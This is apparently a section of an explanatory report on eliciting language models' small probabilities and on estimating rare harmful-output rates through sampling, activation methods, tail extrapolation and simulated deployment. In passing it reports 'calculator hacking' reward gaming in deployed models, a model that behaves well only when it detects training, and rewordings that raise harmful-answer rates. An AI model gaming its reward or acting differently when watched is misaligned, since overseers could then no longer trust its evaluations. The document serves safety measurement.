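People round probabilities, and a model that does the same could lose most of the information in a small probability. Rounding to the nearest 5% turns everything below 2.5% into zero. Rounding to the nearest power of ten, such as 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, does much less harm because it changes the answer by a factor of at most 3.2.

The available studies of rounding cover tasks other than forecasting. When *One Size Fits None* (2026) asked models how to divide an investment portfolio, between 89% and 100% of the percentages were multiples of 5, though requiring a web search lowered the share to 63–69% for the GPT-5.4 models. But *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions avoid round numbers when asked to pick a number, and almost never choose a multiple of ten between 1 and 100. How much a model rounds therefore depends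 on the task, and neither study shows whether it would round a probability such as 1 in 3,000.

Models also give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. Taking the median of five answers usually improves the score. In the training study described below, it lowered an untrained model's Brier score from 0.187 to 0.179. The median reduces random variation but leaves any error that all five answers share. Asking for several estimates does not reliably remove bias either, according to *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026).

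### One model, five scoring rules

Developers can train a model to forecast by rewarding it with a proper score once the outcome is known. To test whether the choice of rule matters, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, 2026) trained OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B separately with each of five rules: the log score, the Brier score, the spherical score and two members of the beta family, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8). The spherical score divides the probability given to what happened by √(*q*² + (1 − *q*)²), where *q* is the reported probability of the event.

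The questions came from news events between July 2024 and January 2026, such as whether a candidate would win an election or a government would suspend a tariff. For each question, the model received summaries of articles published before a cutoff date and generated eight answers, each ending in a probability. Training compared each answer's score with the average of the eight, then made above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. The 200 rounds of training used at most 6,400 of the 7,076 training questions.

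The table shows the results on 965 other questions. Calibration error is the average gap between forecasts and observed frequencies in ten equal bins. Discrimination is the chance that an event that happened had received a higher probability than one that did not.

| Rule used as the reward | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.5132 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
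| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.5185 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| No training | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

Training improved the Brier score under every rule. For comparison, always answering 28.5%, the share of test events that happened, would have scored 0.204. All the trained versions used low probabilities much more often than the untrained model, and most were better calibrated, which suggests that the untrained model's forecasts had been too high.

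Answer length also varied with the scoring rule used in training. The version trained on the spherical score averaged 363 tokens (short pieces of text) per answer, while the Beta(8,8) version averaged 2,692 and forecast worse. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to divide each version's improvement into three parts: less systematic bias, more information about the outcome and less random noise. The Brier version gained more from information than the log version, which gained more from reduced noise.

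The differences in overall accuracy are small enough to be due to chance. Turtel and colleagues repeated the training three times for the log and Brier rules, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training.

| Trained on | Brier score in each run | Average | Log score in each run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1638, 0.1644, 0.1670 | 0.1651 | −0.5096, −0.5099, −0.5184 | −0.5126 |
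| Brier | 0.1682, 0.1669, 0.1635 | 0.1662 | −0.5263, −0.5268, −0.5195 | −0.5242 |

In the main comparison, the Brier-trained version had the better Brier score by 0.0005. Over the repeated runs, the log-trained version had the better average Brier score, and the three Brier-trained runs differed by up to 0.0047. The log score separates the two rules more clearly, because every log-trained run beat every Brier-trained run, which would happen 1 time in 20 if the choice of rule made no difference. The difference in information and noise also persisted across the repeated runs.

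Training seems to help mainly by improving how a model turns evidence into a probability. Ye and colleagues trained another model, GLM-4.5-Air, both to search for news and to forecast. They then gave the trained and untrained versions the articles that the other had found. When both versions read the same articles, the trained version's Brier score was about 0.06 better. Replacing the untrained version's articles with the trained version's, while keeping the forecasting model the same, improved the score by only 0.011 to 0.016.

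### How the same ideal answer can teach different habits

Because all five rules are strictly proper, a model that could learn each question's probability perfectly would make the same forecasts under any of them. In practice, training stops after a limited number of questions and the model uses the same weights for all of them, so the rule determines which mistakes the model corrects first and how much error it accepts on some questions to reduce error on others.

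Suppose the model writes only two answers to each question. Training pushes it towards the answer with the better score, and the strength of the push depends on the gap between the two scores.

| Two forecasts | Outcome | Gap in Brier score | Gap in log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | Either | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 | Event does not happen | 0.0001 | 0.009 |
| 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 | Event happens | 0.018 | 2.3 |

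Under the Brier score, the push from a rare event that does not happen is about 2,000 times weaker than the push from the first question, so in a short training run the model will mostly learn about questions like the first one. Under the log score, it is only 45 times weaker. If the rare event does happen, the push under the log score is more than five times as strong as the push from the first question, and about 250 times as strong as when the event does not happen. A model trained with the log score therefore learns more about small probabilities, but what it learns depends heavily on whether any rare events occurred in the training data.

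A common training step can entirely remove the incentive to forecast honestly. Many developers divide the scores for each question's group of answers by their standard deviation, so that every question has a similar weight in training. With two answers per question, the weights are exactly equal, however far apart the two scores are. The lower forecast scores better whenever the event does not happen, so training drives the forecast towards zero for any event less likely than not. The scoring rule that awards points equal to the probability given to the actual outcome has the same fault.

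Ye and colleagues derived the distorted probability that training pushes a model toward when groups of answers are large. It equals each outcome's true probability divided by the standard deviation of the model's scores under that outcome, rescaled so that the outcomes total 100%. Suppose the evidence supports 1 in 100, but half of a model's answers are 1 in 1,000 and half are 1 in 100. Training would push the model as if the true probability were about 1 in 25,000 under the log score, or 1 in 18,000 under the Brier score.

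In Ye and colleagues' experiments, this step made forecasts too extreme and worsened both scores. The model still picked the right outcome about as often as before, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. Turtel and colleagues only subtracted the group's average score, which does not cause this problem.

### Too few rare events to learn from

We can learn little about forecasting catastrophes from Turtel and colleagues' results, because their questions concerned fairly likely events. About 27% of the events in the training set happened, and 28.5% of those in the test set. Suppose a tenth of the training questions had a true probability of 1 in 1,000. There would be a 49% chance that none of those events happened, in which case the lowest forecast would have earned the highest reward on every one of those questions. With the same share, the test set would contain about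 97 such questions, and there would be a 91% chance that none of the events happened, so the test could hardly show whether the model had learned anything about them.

Turtel and colleagues also scored any forecast below 0.1% as if it were 0.1%, so the rewards did not distinguish between forecasts below that level. (Clipping the forecast avoids the incentive to report zero that a floor on the score would create.) On the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard, the models' median estimate for an AI catastrophe within twelve months was 0.01%, a tenth of the smallest probability this training could reward.

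The study also didn't test a rule designed for tiny probabilities. Beta(2,8), which Turtel and colleagues describe as more sensitive to low-probability forecasts, puts the most weight at 12.5% and none at zero. Only 0.34% of its weight falls on probabilities below 1%, compared with 1% for the Brier score. Of the five rules, only the log score keeps giving more weight as probabilities get smaller, and clipping stops that at 1 in 1,000. The main comparison used one seed per rule, so repeating it could change the ranking of the spherical and beta rules.

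A training set for rare events would need to be much larger. If each event had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, developers would need 10,000 questions to include about ten events that happened, which is more questions than Turtel and colleagues had in total.

### Consistency checks

When no outcome is available, a tester can still ask a model several related questions and check whether its answers are consistent with the laws of probability. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election. At least one answer must be wrong, because the two probabilities add up to more than 100%.

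The table shows how such checks work for small probabilities. In each row, the model has estimated in a separate conversation that the chance of an AI disaster killing at least 100,000 people next year is 1 in 10,000.

| Law | Model's other answers | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | No such disaster: 99.9% | This implies a disaster risk of 1 in 1,000 |
| A special case cannot be likelier than the general one | A disaster that kills over a million: 1 in 5,000 | The larger disaster is twice as likely as any disaster |
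| Causes that cannot occur together add up to no more than the total | Cyberattack only, pathogen only, any other single cause: 1 in 20,000 each | The three add up to 1.5 in 10,000 |
| A disaster by one route cannot be likelier than a disaster by any route | An AI system escapes its developer's control: 5%. Disaster if it does: 1% | Multiplying gives 1 in 2,000 for this route alone |

A tester should measure these contradictions as ratios. In the first row the two answers disagree tenfold, but they add up to 99.91%, only 0.09 percentage points short of 100%. The election answers are off by 20 points. A tester who ignored gaps smaller than one point would pass the model on every row of the table.

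A contradiction also gives a lower limit on the model's error. If two answers imply probabilities for the same event that differ by a factor of ten, at least one is wrong by a factor of about 3.2 or more, whatever the true probability is. The check does not show which answer is wrong. Asking the questions in separate conversations matters because a model that sees them together can make its answers match without making either more accurate.

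Some sets of answers are consistent with the laws of probability but still need an explanation. For example, the dashboard's median forecasts for an AI catastrophe are 0.01% within twelve months, 0.47% by 2030 and 12.3% by 2100. For all three to be right, the yearly risk would have to jump at least fourteenfold after the first year and then stay at roughly 0.2% for the rest of the century. Rapid AI progress could explain the jump, but it is less clear why the risk would then level off. Each figure is the median of four models' answers, so perhaps no single model's answers follow this pattern. A tester could check by asking each model for the risk in 2027, 2028 and 2029 separately and seeing whether its answers show the same jump.

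A model can pass every consistency check and still be wrong. If it divided the probability of the disaster, and of every way the disaster could happen, by 100 and raised the probability of no disaster to match, its answers would still be consistent. Similarly, an optimist and a pessimist about AI can both be consistent even if their probabilities of disaster differ by a factor of 1,000.

Consistency still provides some evidence of skill. Daniel Paleka and colleagues built automated consistency checks for language models and found that models with more consistent answers tended to have better Brier scores on questions that later resolved. Yang and colleagues found that most of the models they tested correctly handled mutually exclusive or nested contracts. Both results come from ordinary questions, where a contradiction of a few percentage points is easy to see and the Brier score is a reasonable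 measure of accuracy.

### Prompts and response formats

The wording of a question could change a model's small probabilities as much as it changes people's. Yang and colleagues found that changing the prompt or the method of estimating probabilities left most models' calibration stable. But they used 100 events from their market data and did not analyze the unlikely ones separately. Turtel and colleagues used one format throughout, a number between 0.0 and 1.0, with 0.75 as the example.

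*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tests whether a model can describe a probability, given as a number from 0 to 100, in words and then turn its own words back into that number. The error is the difference between the original number and the recovered one, so turning 0.1% into 1% counts as a smaller error than turning 50% into 52%. A model could therefore score well and still confuse "very unlikely" events whose probabilities differ tenfold.

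No published study appears to have asked language models for the same rare-event probabilities as percentages, as decimals and as "1 in X". Such a test would be easier to run than a survey of people, because a researcher can ask the same model every version of a question a thousand times, each in a fresh conversation. Some questions should have answers that can be calculated, such as the chance that several independent parts all fail. The parts should be invented for the test, because a model may remember published odds, such as those of a lightning strike.

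## How can a model's rate of rare failures be estimated and checked?

Testers can measure the share of inputs on which a particular model gives a particular bad answer, whereas an AI takeover has no measurable rate. A tester who has the model can run it and count the failures. If they are too rare to count, the tester can estimate their rate from what happens inside the network. For a small model, the tester can then check the estimate by brute force.

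### Why plain sampling returns zero

The simplest method is to run the model on *N* random inputs and divide the number of failures by *N*. If the true rate is one in a billion and *N* is 65,536, there is a 99.993% chance of seeing no failures, which gives an estimate of zero. The smallest nonzero estimate, from a single failure, is 1 in 65,536, about 15,000 times too high.

If the true rate is *p*, sampling has an expected squared error of about *p*/*N*, while always guessing zero has a squared error of *p*². Sampling therefore does worse than guessing zero once *p* falls below 1/*N* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*).

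Wu and Hilton (2024) created a test problem for this difficulty in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal digits or fragments of Python code. Each model always outputs the token (a word or piece of a word) with the highest score. The task is to estimate how often a random input makes the model output one particular token, which stands in for a dangerous answer.

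Wu and Hilton ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs of each kind to find the true rates. They then chose up to 256 tokens for each kind of input, with rates between 1 in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each method about 65,536 runs of the model.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes the failure common and then corrects for having done so. The tester draws inputs from a new distribution that favours those likely to cause the failure. Each failure then counts as

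(ordinary probability of the input) / (probability of the input under the new distribution)

and an input that causes no failure counts as zero. The average over all the samples is an unbiased estimate of the ordinary rate.

Suppose an input consists of three words, each drawn from 1,000 equally likely words, and the model fails on only one sequence, so its failure rate is one in a billion. If the tester gives the word from that sequence a 50% chance in each position, about an eighth of the samples cause a failure. Each failure counts as one billionth divided by an eighth, or 8 billionths, so the average over all samples comes to about one billionth. With 65,536 samples, the standard error is about 1% of the true rate.

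The hard part is finding a suitable distribution. Wu and Hilton's first method measures how much each token in each position raises the target's score, then makes the tokens that raise it more likely to be sampled. It treats the positions separately, so it can miss tokens that raise the score only in combination. Their second method takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring changes that raise the score.

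Both methods can miss a route to the failure. If a second sequence of three different words also caused it, the new distribution in the example would produce that sequence about once in 8 billion samples, and the estimate would almost always be half the true rate. If the search finds no failure, the estimate is zero. Some failures are practically impossible to find by searching. Wu and Hilton describe a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output. The rate of that output is still easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

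### Quadratic Logit Decomposition

Wu and Hilton's Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) doesn't need to find an input that causes the failure. Just before choosing a token, these models represent the input as 512 numbers, called activations, from which they calculate a score (logit) for every token. QLD works in four steps:

1. Run the model on *n* random inputs and record the activations.
2. Choose a direction in which a change in the activations pushes the model towards the target token, and split each record into its part along that direction and the remainder.
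3. Combine every first part with every remainder, which gives *n*² artificial records.
4. Calculate the share of artificial records that would produce the target token.

Pairing every first part with every remainder from 65,536 runs gives 4.3 billion combinations, and sorting the records means the tester doesn't have to check each combination. Suppose the model outputs the token only when both parts are unusually large, and each is large once in 32,000 inputs. The tester would expect about two large first parts and two large remainders, almost certainly from different inputs. Recombining them gives about four combinations in which both parts are large, or roughly one in a billion.

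That answer is right only if the two parts are independent, but the method guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. If the remainder were large in 10% of the cases where the first part was large, the true rate would be 1 in 320,000 and the estimate would be about 3,200 times too low. In practice, Parulekar and Liu found that QLD mostly overestimates, especially for the rarest tokens. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its accuracy levelled off but was still worse than importance sampling's, so they attribute the error to the independence assumption.

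### Adaptive multilevel splitting

Parulekar and Liu adapted a third approach, adaptive multilevel splitting, which replaces one very rare event with a chain of fairly common ones. The score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, and the model outputs the target when this reaches zero. The method starts with 2,000 records of ordinary activations and repeats these steps:

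1. Set a threshold that about 40% of the records exceed.
2. Discard the rest and copy the survivors until there are 2,000 records again.
3. Move each record by 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the threshold.

The estimated rate is the product of the shares that survived. If 40% survive each of 22 rounds, and 57% of the records then reach zero in the last round, the estimate is

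0.4²² × 0.57 ≈ 0.000000001

or one in a billion. In the ideal case, 2,000 records would be enough to estimate this product with a standard error of about 13%.

The actual errors are much larger because the random steps follow a fitted distribution that only approximates the model's activations. Parulekar and Liu tested this on 12 rare tokens with hexadecimal inputs. When they fitted a bell curve, 92% of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low, compared with 8% when they fitted the heavier-tailed distribution they normally used. The random steps can also reach activations that no real input would produce.

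### The best method depends on which error is worse

Parulekar and Liu compared their method with the others on Wu and Hilton's test problem. The table shows the average Shifted-Power Bregman loss at α = 1.5, which penalizes overestimates and underestimates roughly equally, and at α = 2, which penalizes underestimates more. Lower losses are better, and losses are comparable only within the same α.

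| Method | 1 layer, α = 1.5 | 2 layers, α = 1.5 | 4 layers, α = 1.5 | 1 layer, α = 2 | 2 layers, α = 2 | 4 layers, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilevel splitting | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,550 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,020 | 857 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |

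At α = 1.5, multilevel splitting wins clearly on two of the three models and narrowly on the third. At α = 2, QLD wins on all three. The penalty at α = 2 is up to 992 for an estimate 1,000 times too low but only 5.9 for one 1,000 times too high, so a few severe underestimates outweigh many of QLD's overestimates.

Importance sampling comes last because it often returned zero. Wu and Hilton had ranked it first, but before scoring the methods they adjusted every method's estimates using the known true rates, which isn't possible for a model whose failure rate is unknown.

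None of the methods is accurate. At α = 1.5, an estimator that was 100 times too high for every token would have a loss of about 16, close to the best result in the table. A few very large errors inflate the average losses, but the standard deviation of multilevel splitting's errors across tokens was between 0.7 and 3.1 orders of magnitude in repeated runs. Multilevel splitting also takes 300 to 400 times as long per token as QLD. Its advantage is greatest for the rarest tokens. For rates above about 1 in 2 million, QLD did better on the two larger models even at α = 1.5.

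The tester therefore has to decide which error is worse before choosing a method. QLD tends to overestimate, which is useful if an underestimate could lead to the release of a dangerous model. Multilevel splitting may be better if a false alarm would block a safe model or take engineers away from a real problem.

A tester can also correct the estimate for uncertainty directly. Suppose the true rate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centered on the estimate, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The average true rate is then about 14 times the estimate, and reporting that average gives the best expected score under any strictly proper rule. QLD's overestimates may happen to provide part of this correction.

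Calculating a rate from the network's weights alone would avoid sampling. Wu and colleagues do this by tracking how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, they estimated rates 100 times smaller than 1/*N* with a relative error under 30%. So far this works well only for simple, untrained networks with random weights.

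### From single tokens to whole answers

Dangerous answers are usually many words long and can take many forms, so Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply importance sampling to whole answers. They make an unsafe version of a model by shifting its activations towards harmful behaviour, sample answers from it, and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. Another model classifies which answers are harmful. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

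Angell and colleagues found that rare harmful answers were widespread across 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. The model's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

Harmless-looking rewording also changed the rates enormously. The model Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to a request about spreading xenophobia was about one in a million, but it was 19% for the most dangerous of 25 rewordings. The first figure is less certain, because the 10,000 ordinary samples used for comparison are too few to confirm such a low rate.

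The judge's mistakes limit how small a rate anyone can measure, just as wrongly recorded outcomes do in a forecasting tournament.

### Extrapolating from a small test to deployment

Even an accurate rate for each test request doesn't show how bad the worst request in deployment will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the worst requests in a small test. For each request, they estimate the probability *p* that the model gives the bad answer and convert it to the score

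ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

They then rank the requests by score and fit a straight line to the ten highest:

ln(share of requests with a score above ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

Extending the line gives the score that only one request in 100,000 should exceed, even if the test had only 1,000 requests.

For example, suppose the line gives a *p* of 1 in 1,000,000 for the worst request in 100 and 1 in 100,000 for the worst in 1,000. −ln *p* has then fallen by a sixth, from 13.8 to 11.5. On a straight line, it falls by a sixth of its current value with each further tenfold increase in requests. The forecast *p* for the worst request is therefore about 1 in 15,000 among 10,000 requests and 1 in 3,000 among 100,000.

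Jones and colleagues tested the straight-line method on Claude models with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all test sizes, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The straight-line forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and the bell-curve forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

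They also forecast the chance of at least one bad answer in a whole deployment. That chance can be high even if no single request is very dangerous.

The method assumes that the test contains the same kinds of request as deployment. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a dangerous kind of prompt that occurs once in 100 million prompts. A test of a million prompts would probably include none, while a deployment of ten billion would include about 100. A line fitted to the other prompts' scores cannot predict what happens on these.

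Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The method underestimated the highest risk for all 11 models they tested. To reduce such errors, they fine-tune the model itself so that a line fitted to a small set of inputs correctly predicts the worst scores in a larger set. In a game where a model must never reveal a password, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. It also lowered the worst-case risk about as much as training directly against that risk did. The fine-tuning can help only with kinds of input that the larger set contains.

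Angell and colleagues used their own estimates for whole answers in place of Jones and colleagues' fixed sentence, and found that they could use 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst cases in the other 70% well. This was an easier test because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first, and because the random split would have put versions of nearly every original request in both groups.

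### Checking forecasts against real use

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares predicted failure rates with those in real use. Before release, the researchers take real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, remove a response and have the new model write its own. Another model then counts instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they repeat the count on the new model's real conversations.

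The predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, it did not score better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's (p = 0.66).

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how the model's tools behave. If the simulation had reproduced the real environment perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

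They averaged a version of log loss over all the categories, which has the same drawback as mixing rare and common questions in a tournament. If something happens in 1% of conversations, a forecast of 1.5% has a larger expected excess loss than the 21-fold underestimate of calculator hacking.

The simulation also cannot detect failures as rare as those that matter for catastrophes. Williams and colleagues say they could expect to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if its rate were at least about 0.003%, or 1 in 33,000. At a rate just below that, a service that handles a billion requests a day could have nearly 30,000 cases a day.

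### From a failure rate to the probability of a catastrophe

A measured failure rate applies only to the inputs in the test. Suppose a model fails on 1 in a billion ordinary inputs but on 1 in 100 inputs of a kind that attackers have found. If 1 in 100,000 inputs is of that kind, the overall failure rate is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the rate measured on ordinary inputs. Attackers also adapt their requests to the model's answers, which a fixed test set doesn't capture.

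The model itself might behave differently in deployment. Wu and Hilton discuss a model that looks for clues about whether it is in training and behaves well only if it is. They suggest testing on a distribution so broad that it gives some probability, however small, to every input the model could meet in deployment. A low estimated failure rate on that distribution would be more reassuring, but even on far simpler inputs, existing methods have at best come within a few orders of magnitude of the true rate.

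Estimating a failure rate also requires a definition of the failure. Nobody had defined calculator hacking before GPT-5.1, so no estimate of known failures would have included it. Williams and colleagues therefore also searched the simulated conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour, and found that this search would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. Such a search can find only what its auditing model flags as misbehaviour.

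Finally, most bad answers do no serious harm. For one route to disaster, a rough calculation is

expected catastrophes a year = requests a year × failure rate × chance that a failure leads to a catastrophe

Suppose a service handles a billion requests a day and fails on one in a billion, which gives 365 failures a year. The yearly risk of catastrophe is about 1 in 2,700 if each failure has a one in a million chance of leading to one, and about 1 in 2.7 million if that chance is one in a billion. Even a perfect measurement of the failure rate would not reduce this thousandfold difference. The chance that a failure leads to a catastrophe depends on what the user does next, whether other safeguards work and how much damage one mistake can do, and experts usually have to estimate it using their judgment.
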